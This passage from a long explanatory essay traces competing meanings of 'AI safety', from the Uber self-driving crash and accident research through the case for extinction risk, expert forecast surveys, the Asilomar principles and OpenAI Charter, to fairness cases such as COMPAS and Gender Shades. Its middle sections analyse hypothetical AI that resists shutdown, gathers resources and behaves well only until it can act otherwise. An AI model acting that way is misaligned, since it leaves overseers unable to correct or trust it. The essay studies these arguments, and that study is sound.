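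The accident sense of AI safety describes part of the Uber crash well. A system that keeps changing its classification of an object, and doesn't respond cautiously to its own uncertainty, has the weakness that Amodei and colleagues described under distributional shift. In DeepMind's terms, the changing classifications were a failure of robustness, and the rule against braking to soften a crash was a failure of specification. Assurance fits less well, because Uber had the equipment to monitor its operators but did not use it enough, and no improvement to the algorithm would have changed that.

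Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, treat the crash as a case of unsafe exploration, because Uber was collecting data for its system by driving an unfinished version among the public. They note that a car in public testing is expected to fail. If so, the failure was unintended but to some extent expected, and the important question is what protected people when it happened. However, Raji and Dobbe overstate the board's finding when they write that it declared safety culture the official cause. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's safety culture.

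Officials handled the death as a matter of road safety. In its summary, findings and recommendations, the NTSB referred to an "automated driving system" and never to artificial intelligence. It later filed the case with its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. It addressed its recommendations to Uber, the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona and the association of vehicle licensing authorities. It wanted companies to be required to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary, before testing on public roads, and Arizona to have experts review each permit application.

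Two public radio reports also treated the crash as a story about a car. Connecticut Public concentrated on what the car and its operator had done, and WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* on the finding that the design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Two reports are too few to represent the whole press. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, included the year's self-driving deaths in a list of AI scandals. Driverless cars were a standard example in discussions of AI safety, yet when one killed a pedestrian, the officials who investigated did not need the term, because they already had an agency, a vocabulary and a set of remedies for road accidents.

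### What safety engineers objected to

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, makes the engineers' case most directly in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The paper draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety who has studied accidents in software-controlled systems for decades. On this view, safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers, work instructions and surroundings, so nobody can call a model safe in isolation, just as nobody can call a brake pedal safe without knowing what it is attached to.

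Dobbe thinks AI researchers have confused safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it consistently does what it should, but it can still be dangerous, as when an accurate facial recognition system helps someone persecute a minority. Safe systems can also include unreliable components. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. The Uber crash supports the point that safety depends on the whole system, since the car reported no sensor or system failure and still killed Herzberg. It is a less clear example of reliable parts causing an accident, because the software plainly did not perceive her reliably.

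Dobbe was criticising an international report on AI safety from 2025, but he and Deborah Raji had made a similar complaint about the 2016 paper. They argue that the problems it lists concern what a developer can control, such as the reward and the training conditions, while real failures also involve users, managers and people who never chose to use the system. Another of their cases is a cancer advice tool based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent 62 million dollars over five years. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so the tool relied on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help doctors. The resulting lack of feedback resembles a problem of scalable oversight, though it had a legal cause. Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to fit three of the five problems, so the cases can show that the list is incomplete but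 not how often the omissions matter.

The 2016 paper contains a partial reply. Amodei and colleagues knew about the older field and praised engineers who had mathematically verified the aircraft collision avoidance system used in the United States, but said such verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. That is a good reason for new research. They wrote that their methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or a designer's careful thought about each product.

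This answers the charge that machine learning researchers were unaware of safety engineering, but not the charge of narrowness. The paper discusses human oversight mainly as a shortage of feedback or of time to check a machine's actions. Uber's operator probably had enough time but wasn't looking. Engineers had long treated such behaviour as part of their subject, and the entry for *safety* in Electropedia, the official vocabulary of electrical engineering, mentions human behaviour among the factors that standards have to balance.

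Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, see more continuity between the two fields, concluding that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering and that people are wrong to equate it with existential risk. They searched academic databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, including the one by Amodei and colleagues, and kept 383 papers after screening. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, building on a DeepMind classification. The most common was noise and outliers, where systems fail on messy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covered agents that tamper with their own rewards and included the few papers directly about extinction.

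The review is good evidence that accident research made up most of the peer-reviewed work. It is weaker evidence about what people meant by "AI safety", because the search also looked for words beginning with "robust" and "align" and so could include papers that never used the phrase. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the writing on extinction appeared.

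Their claim of continuity rests largely on similarities between the two fields. Researchers in both want systems that withstand disturbances and stay within set limits, but that would also be true if machine learning researchers had worked out the same ideas without reading the engineers' work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found relatively little research that tested robots and other physical systems in real conditions, which is the kind of evidence Raji and Dobbe had asked for.

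## Safety as the prevention of human extinction

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left superintelligence out of their paper, but Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell made it central to their public case. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that, faced with the prospect of an intelligence explosion, "we humans are like small children playing with a ...", a line quoted by BioEdge. According to The Edge's *Will AI Be Humanity's Last Act?*, Russell told a lecture audience in the mid-2010s that the arrival of AGI would matter more than any earlier event in human history and might also end that history.

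The argument for treating AI safety as the prevention of human extinction has five steps. First, machines may exceed people in intelligence. Second, greater intelligence doesn't bring better goals. Third, most goals give a machine reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Fourth, nobody could undo a serious mistake with such a machine. Fifth, work on the problem therefore has to begin long before the machine exists. Critics who rejected the conclusion seldom rejected every step, and different critics rejected different steps.

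### Machines may come to exceed people

I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Burden and colleagues quote this condition in full.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at MIT, thought the worry rested on "a fundamental error", in which people saw real advances in one aspect of AI and overlooked the "enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". Both quotations appear in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), which surveys sceptical arguments in order to refute them. Brooks had a point that a program that labels photographs is far from a general intelligence. But Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that is good at getting results, whether or not it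 is sentient.

After Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk issued public warnings about AI, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in a coming superintelligence to religious belief in an end of days in *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He also objected to forecasts based on accelerating progress, arguing that acceleration doesn't show we are close to a goal if we don't know how far away it is.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter in 2016 by asking AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. He was unhappy that Bostrom relied on earlier polls of experts, chiefly the one in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Müller and Bostrom had polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. The typical respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. Of those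 who replied to Etzioni, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter ruled superintelligence out. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni's survey had asked about dates, not about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. They noted Bostrom's statement that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being imminent or on anyone being able to date one. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but it doesn't show how often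 that happens.

Etzioni was less dismissive than his conclusion suggests. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" for anyone looking 50 or 100 years ahead. He and Russell therefore nearly agreed on the first step, but they disagreed about whether such a distant risk deserved attention yet.

### Intelligence does not bring good goals

Bostrom's second step was the orthogonality thesis, that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end. The thesis is hard to deny under that definition, because skill at planning doesn't determine what the plans are for. It rules out the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that making paperclips is pointless and adopt a better goal.

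The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the thesis but used it to argue against Bostrom's conclusion. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that being intelligent is different from wanting power, so there is no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want it. In his view, people desire dominance because of evolution, and engineers need not copy that desire into machines. He also found the paperclip story incoherent because it requires a machine intelligent enough to rearrange the planet but not to understand what its makers meant.

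The reply to his complaint about stupidity is that a machine can understand the purpose of an instruction and still not pursue it. Russell gave a mathematical version in a response to Lanier's essay. If a system optimises an outcome that depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose a delivery company uses a program to minimise the minutes per parcel and leaves fuel out of the formula. The program will use any amount of fuel to save a second, even if it has a flawless model of what fuel costs and why the company cares. Burden and colleagues describe a system that runs forced experiments on people in order to cure cancer.

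Pinker could fairly answer that engineers test their products before giving them control of the world. The strength of that answer depends on whether engineers could still correct the machine once they noticed the problem.

### Most goals give reasons to survive

In the 2000s the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that goal-seeking systems would develop certain "drives" whatever their goal. A system can't achieve its goal if it no longer exists, so it has reason to preserve itself. It also has reason to acquire resources and improve its abilities, since these help with nearly every task, and to resist changes to its goal, since it would then stop working towards the present one. Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". This answers Pinker's point about dominance, since a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, just as a person who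 dislikes money may still need some to travel.

Giving the machine a modest goal doesn't obviously help. Bostrom imagined telling it to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. There would always be some chance that it had miscounted, so it could gain a little by counting again, and a little more by turning the planet into counting equipment.

An off switch is also harder to design than it sounds. Burden and colleagues describe work by Nate Soares and others at MIRI on how much a machine should value its own shutdown. Suppose the machine expects to earn 10 points by finishing its task. It has reason to keep people away from the button if shutdown is worth nothing, and to provoke them into pressing it if shutdown is worth 20. Even a value of exactly 10 makes the machine reckless. A gamble that yields 20 points or nothing with equal chances is worth 10 on average. If the machine can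 force a shutdown after losing and collect 10 anyway, the gamble is worth 15, so the machine will prefer it to a safe 10.

All of this assumes that the machine maximises an expected score. Burden and colleagues note that people, the most generally intelligent creatures known, don't obviously do this, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. This seems a better objection than most that critics made at the time, because the drives are much less certain without that assumption.

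Lanier's objection was practical. He asked readers to imagine cheap, printable drones that kill people, and argued that it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sent them out. In his view, the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and society should control that. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in effect replies that a superintelligence could use any electronic device within reach, from laboratory equipment to nuclear warning systems, and could destroy humanity as casually as builders destroy an ant colony. Lanier is right about his drones, where the algorithm is no more resourceful than the teenagers, but controls on one kind of hardware would do less against an opponent able to find another.

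### Nobody could undo the mistake

Dafoe and Russell wrote that the risk came from the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying a system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem in 1960, and they considered it still unsolved. Irreversibility separates this sense of AI safety from the accident sense. OpenAI could rewrite the reward after the boat race, but designers would get only one attempt with a machine that had both a reason and the ability to prevent the rewrite.

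The most serious objection came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who argued in 2019 that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that people would learn from the smaller failures. He gave the example of fairness, where a large body of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail, which is true but gives no reason to expect the worst case.

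Bostrom had offered a stronger answer, the "treacherous turn", in *Superintelligence*. While a machine is still weak enough for people to stop, it has reason to behave well whatever its goals, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of how it would act later. Shah could still be right, since clumsy systems would fail visibly before skilled deceivers existed, but a run of successful fixes could give false confidence.

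### Work must begin early

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had helped to found Google Brain, made the best-known objection to the last step. He compared fear of evil machines to worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the "future is so uncertain" that such concerns gave researchers nothing definite to work on, and he preferred immediate, well-defined problems. The computer scientist Michael Littman said that designing safeguards for AGI in 2015 was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars".

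Russell later replied to the Mars comparison in a passage that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He said that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. A closer analogy, he argued, would be a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe. Dafoe and Russell also asked whether Etzioni would ignore climate change because its worst effects were decades away. When Etzioni complained that pessimists forgot AI's benefits, such as fewer car accidents, they answered that nobody tells nuclear engineers to stop studying meltdowns because electricity is useful.

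None of this fully answers Littman's objection. AI researchers in 2016 did not know what kind of machine they would have to make safe, while climate scientists already knew what carbon dioxide was and how it trapped heat.

*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Etzioni's later suggestion to watch for warning signs, including programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. This plan works only if the signs appear early enough to complete the safety research. If they appear five years before a dangerous machine and the research takes twenty, a society that waits for them is fifteen years late. In 2018 nobody knew either number, which gave some reason to start early but little guidance on how much to spend.

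### What machine learning researchers thought

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues put these questions to AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in machine learning, and 352 (21 per cent) answered in May and June 2016. The invitation left out the survey's subject to limit self-selection by people with strong views. Respondents had fewer citations on average than non-respondents (2,741 against 4,528) and less time in the field. But neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates respondents gave, so these differences probably did little to distort the results.

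The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave it a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, or by about 2061. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent only after 122 years. The change from "tasks" to "occupations" moved the answer by 77 years, even though the two questions are logically very close, since a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every job.

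Answers also depended on whether researchers were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent or for the chance by a given year. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because no one knew which was more accurate. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America expected it in 74. People who quoted "45 years" as the expert view in 2018 were quoting an average of widely differing answers.

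The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" and a 20 per cent chance that it would be extremely good. The 5 per cent figure covered other extremely bad outcomes as well as extinction.

Respondents' views on Russell's argument, which the survey excerpted, are less well known. Seventy per cent thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 per cent thought work on it was less valuable at that time than work on other problems in the field, and only about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. Majorities therefore agreed with Russell that the problem was real and with Ng that it could wait. Even so, 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and only 12 per cent wanted less.

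### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

A larger survey in 2023 reached 2,778 AI researchers. One version of its question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was again 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

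The forecast dates have moved much more. In 2016 respondents expected it to be 80 to 124 years before AI could do an AI researcher's job, depending on where they had studied. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up.

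Less than a year earlier, the same forecasters had been moving in the opposite direction. At the end of December 2025 they put superintelligence at 2034, about three years later than their previous model had implied, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. A broader panel of experts was more cautious still. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

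Exact dates are therefore unreliable, but progress since 2016 has clearly been faster than forecast. Respondents then gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would routinely prove publishable theorems within about 43 years. By October 2026 OpenAI had released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, and Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a newspaper headline in which a mathematician laments that the company has "annihilated my field of research". Klainerman also collects personal estimates of extinction risk, which are not a survey sample. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 per cent, with no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

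The critics' most popular argument in 2018 was that it was too soon to worry about human extinction from AI, and it has held up worst. Their objections to predictions about what a superintelligent machine would do have held up better, because the prospect of building one soon is not evidence of how it would behave.

### Asilomar and the OpenAI Charter

The extinction sense of "AI safety" first appeared in institutional documents in cautious language. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered more than a hundred researchers and others at Asilomar in California to agree on principles for AI. According to Gizmodo, the organisers kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent of those present supported it. The resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contain 23 principles and have since gathered 5,720 signatures.

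Principle 6 of the Asilomar AI Principles, titled "Safety", requires AI systems to be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", a standard that could also apply to ordinary machines such as lifts. The final section, "Longer-term issues", deals with extinction. Principle 21 covers "catastrophic or existential risks", and principle 22 asks for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves. The document thus uses "safety" in both senses, but the principle with that title doesn't mention the one that worried the organisers most. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, used the word more broadly still in comments that the Future of Life Institute published, where he called making AI beneficial for everyone "very central to the safety question".

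The wording helps to explain how 90 per cent could agree. Principle 21 calls for planning "commensurate with their expected impact", so people could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in ten, which would justify an enormous effort, or at zero, which would justify none. Principle 19 states that there is no consensus and that people should only avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. The institute has since become far more direct, and in September 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

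OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the heading "Long-term safety", OpenAI committed itself to the research needed to make AGI safe. It feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

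In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Few companies have made such a promise in writing, but it was easy to escape because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious. Another clause gave OpenAI a reason to keep competing, saying that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The Charter never mentions extinction, so readers have to infer that meaning from the word "safety" alone.

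If Lifland and colleagues are roughly right, a rival could now be near the example trigger that OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave for its promise to step aside. But the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 leave out that promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026.

### Doubt as a political tool

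Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published two papers in 2018 about the debate itself. In the first, he considered whether people might spread doubt about superintelligence for political ends, as tobacco companies had spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer. He thought conditions were favourable for this because large companies stood to profit from AI, many computer scientists were already sceptical, and nobody could resolve the uncertainty by experiment. He also thought academics might play down superintelligence to protect their field, because they remembered how inflated promises had led to funding cuts.

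Baum found only hints that this was happening. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most of the discussion was civil. Etzioni had quoted an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but apologised. Baum named Pinker, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Eric Schmidt as possible cases but admitted that their motives were undocumented. Only two of the 45 AGI projects in a survey he cited dismissed the risks. The paper is best read as a warning about what companies might do later.

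Baum's second paper, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, dealt with false claims about superintelligence. Falsehoods continue to influence people even after they accept a correction, so he preferred preventing misinformation to correcting it. He proposed educating prominent voices, especially AI researchers who specialise in other topics, whom he compared to television weather forecasters speaking about climate. He also suggested damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation and imposing legal requirements like those on tobacco companies.

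The comparison with tobacco is weakest on scientific consensus. By the time courts acted against the cigarette companies, scientists had established that smoking causes cancer. Baum acknowledged that experts had reached no consensus on superintelligence, and the researchers in the Grace survey disagreed on nearly every question about it. Without a consensus, someone would have had to decide which side was misinformed before penalties for misinformation could be imposed.

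Others distrusted the people who raised the alarm. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang treated the fear of superintelligence as a product of Silicon Valley. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later. That reply leaves open what companies then did with the idea. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema from December 2025, argues that stories about superintelligence perform "very intentional political work". Baum had already noted in 2018 that a company could avoid regulation just as well by expressing concern, much as polluters advertise their love of nature.

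## Why bias and job losses were counted separately from safety

In its October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council sorted the harms of AI by what a system is used to do. It put a program that helps a judge set bail under fairness, because the program informs decisions about people, and one that steers a car under safety, because it controls physical equipment.

The Council considered bias and safety technically related because practitioners in both areas try to avoid unintended behaviour and gather evidence that justifies confidence in the system. It also rejected the common belief that an algorithm is biased only if its developers are. Well-intentioned developers can build a biased system because they may not understand it well enough to foresee what it will do.

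The Council's example came from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Some online services require real names and use a model to find accounts with false ones. People who invent a name often choose a fanciful one, so the model may learn to treat any first name that occurs only once in the data as a sign of a false one. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, of which 1,000 have false names, 8,700 belong to people from the majority population, and 300 belong to members of a small ethnic group with its own first names. The model flags every first name that appears once, which catches 800 of the false names. It also flags 87 people from the majority (1 per cent) and 90 from the minority (30 per cent). The minority's rate is higher because many first names in such a small group belong to only one person.

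This model classifies 96 per cent of all accounts correctly, yet members of the minority are thirty times as likely to lose an account unfairly. Nobody singled them out, and the data represent the population accurately. If the minority had 3,000 members, more of its names would recur and the model would wrongly flag a smaller share of its members.

The name model fits the definition of an accident that Amodei and colleagues had published four months earlier, but the Council put it under fairness because the model is used to judge people and doesn't physically move anything.

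### The gorilla labels, COMPAS and Gender Shades

Yampolskiy's list of AI failures included the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and the Council also discussed it under fairness. In testing, the software captioned a high percentage of photos accurately, and the offensive errors were rare. But the model contained nothing about race or the history that made this mistake so much worse than calling a cat a dog. The Council thought the developers could have caught the problem by checking the labels on human faces separately, with people reviewing some of the results.

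*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, drew attention to more serious consequences. It examined COMPAS, a program that courts and jails use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sold it, calculated the scores from the answers to 137 questions, which come from defendants or their criminal records. None of the questions is about race, but one asks whether a parent ever went to jail and another how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret.

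The article begins with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped them when the child's mother came running. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old, had shoplifted tools worth about the same amount and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

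Two cases can't establish a pattern, so the reporters checked the scores of thousands of people, using a method explained in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). They obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, had recorded in 2013 and 2014, kept only the pretrial ones, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 or higher as a prediction of reoffending. For most of the analysis, they defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

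COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly for 59 per cent of white defendants and 63 per cent of Black defendants, but it more often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had labelled 44.9 per cent of Black defendants higher risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had labelled 47.7 per cent of white defendants low risk, against 28.0 per cent of Black defendants. Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher-risk score after the reporters allowed for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender.

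Such a label could lengthen a sentence. Angwin and colleagues report the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecutor and Zilly's defence lawyer agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge looked at his COMPAS scores, called them "about as bad as it could be" and imposed two years in state prison.

Northpointe rejected the analysis. According to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a review of fairness definitions, the company showed that its scores were calibrated. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in every group, so a judge can read a 7 the same way whatever the defendant's race.

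Both sides were right about the numbers. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that no scoring method can meet three conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who won't reoffend do too.

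| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Of these, arrested again | 30 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 75 |
| Of these, arrested again | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Not arrested again, but labelled high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Arrested again, but labelled low risk | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe's defence requires. Yet people in group A who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be labelled high-risk, which is the kind of gap the reporters found. The difference comes from the rates of rearrest, 40 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. If the rates were equal, a program could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but a judge would learn nothing from it about any particular defendant. Kleinberg and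 colleagues point out that the result also applies to scores that people assign without a computer.

The third case was *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Two existing collections of test photographs were unsuitable for comparing skin types because about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in the other had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined the skin types on a six-point medical scale, and the upper three points counted as darker. The table gives the percentage of people each program misclassified.

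| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A company that published only the top row could have presented its product as ready for sale. Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin type alone would also have hidden the worst of the problem, since Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men.

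The African portraits generally had lower resolution than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African pictures, which were good quality and showed people of many skin types. The gap remained, and Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women in those pictures. The study doesn't establish the cause, because the companies had not described their training data. It also tested gender classification, not the identification of suspects, which was the use that worried Buolamwini and Gebru more. They cited an estimate that police face recognition networks in the United States covered at least 117 million people.

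### A field with its own conference

*Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, appeared in 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, which had grown out of a workshop at ICML. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) trace the field's concern with bias to data-mining researchers in the 2000s and to even older worries about computer systems. They say the COMPAS investigation sped up the field's growth, as did legal arguments that biased systems could violate anti-discrimination law.

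Even in 2021, AI safety had no conference of its own. Its researchers met at workshops within the large AI conferences and at talks in laboratories such as OpenAI, and some of their support came from philanthropic organisations concerned with existential risk. Two people who both studied why classifiers fail could therefore have gone to different meetings, one working with lawyers and the other with philosophers who studied extinction.

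Fairness researchers developed their own technical methods. Some worked on individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, and others on group fairness, which requires equal rates of acceptance or error across groups. To meet such a standard, an engineer can change the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. The field also took up legal ideas, such as a person's ability to contest a decision. It became more willing to discuss cases where nobody should look for a technical fix. Andrus and colleagues give the example of police use of facial recognition.

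Andrus and colleagues associate AI safety research with extinction, fair machine learning with inequity, and research on human-robot interaction with accidents. This scheme leaves driverless cars out of AI safety, although they were central to the White House's version in 2016. Both schemes put bias outside safety, even though they defined safety differently. Other scholars have drawn the boundary elsewhere, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's later review counted a great deal of accident research as AI safety.

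Four of the same five researchers warned in another paper, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), that the names "ought not be taken too seriously". They found broad agreement across the fields that AI should be both safe and fair, and thought the fields differed more in their assumptions. Safety researchers often wanted a machine to learn what people value by observing their behaviour, so that its designers would not have to decide. Fairness researchers started from standards that courts, employers and other institutions already used, and tried to express them in a form that a computer could apply. As a result, they routinely argued about which standard to use and who should choose it.

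### Is a biased system an unsafe one?

The gorilla labels had every feature of an accident. The developers didn't want them, the labels caused harm, and better testing could have found the problem. At a 2016 workshop on safety and control, Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended writing a long list of possible bad outcomes and building a specialised test for each. The Council put this advice in its discussion of fairness, directly before the gorilla example.

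Some faults also don't fit the distinction between people and equipment. A driverless car might detect darker-skinned pedestrians less reliably because few of them appear in its training data. This would be unfair, because one group would bear more of the risk, and unsafe, because people could die. Engineers would look for the fault using much the same method as Buolamwini and Gebru, measuring errors separately for each group. It would be odd to call this fault a safety problem in a car but not in a program that identifies suspects for the police.

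Classing bias as a safety problem would also have supported a stricter rule. The Council wrote that if practitioners can't justify confidence that a system is safe and controllable, it "cannot and should not be deployed". State officials would probably expect that justification before approving a new kind of brake, but they didn't hold COMPAS to the same standard. New York State began a pilot for people on probation in 2001 and had extended it to every probation department outside New York City by 2010. The state published its first comprehensive statistical evaluation in 2012, and that evaluation did not examine racial differences, according to Angwin and colleagues.

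But COMPAS also provides the best argument against treating bias as a malfunction. Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, told the reporters it was difficult to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness. "If those are omitted from your risk assessment, accuracy goes down," he said. On this account, the program was predicting arrests as accurately as possible, as its makers and customers wanted. An engineer could equalise the error rates only by giving up something else, such as calibration. Choosing between them means deciding whom a court should protect from which mistake, and programmers have no special authority to decide that.

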